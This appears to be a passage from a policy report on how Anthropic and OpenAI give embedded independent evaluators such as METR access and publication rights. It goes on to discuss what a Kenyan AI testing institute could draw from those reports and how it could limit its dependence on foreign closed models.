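Private testers now have some of the deepest access to frontier models. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

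Anthropic compared the six to the examiners who work inside banks. The comparison is a little generous, because Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss examiners whose findings it dislikes.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

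People who work inside a company can notice things that an outside tester wouldn't know to ask about, such as a safety test that staff keep postponing. This is an advantage over buying access as a customer. But the company chooses its evaluators and agrees on what they will examine. METR works with both companies, so a blind spot in its methods could affect assessments of two of the world's leading developers.

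A company can reasonably redact some information, such as the details of a working jailbreak, but readers should at least be able to see where it has removed something and why. A delay can matter more than a redaction, because if a report arrives two months after a launch, a Kenyan hospital may already have bought the model.

KAISI could use these reports to learn how a foreign model generally behaves. Under the declaration, it might also ask Anthropic to let METR share unpublished findings that affect Kenya.

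### Dependence on foreign models

Segun and colleagues warn that African governments could have little control over the AI and cloud computing their countries use, because American and Chinese companies supply much of it. The American order on Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how quickly access can disappear. A Kenyan lender relying on the model would have had to process loan applications another way for 18 days.

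A testing institute can become dependent on an AI developer. Testers often use a leading closed model to mark other models' answers because it is faster and cheaper than paying people. If the developer withdraws or changes that model, the institute can't repeat its earlier tests exactly. The model may also score its own developer's products too highly.

KAISI could protect itself fairly cheaply by keeping an open-weight model on its own computers and checking a sample of the model's marks against those of Kenyan reviewers. Nobody abroad could switch the model off during an assessment, though it would probably be less capable than the best closed models.
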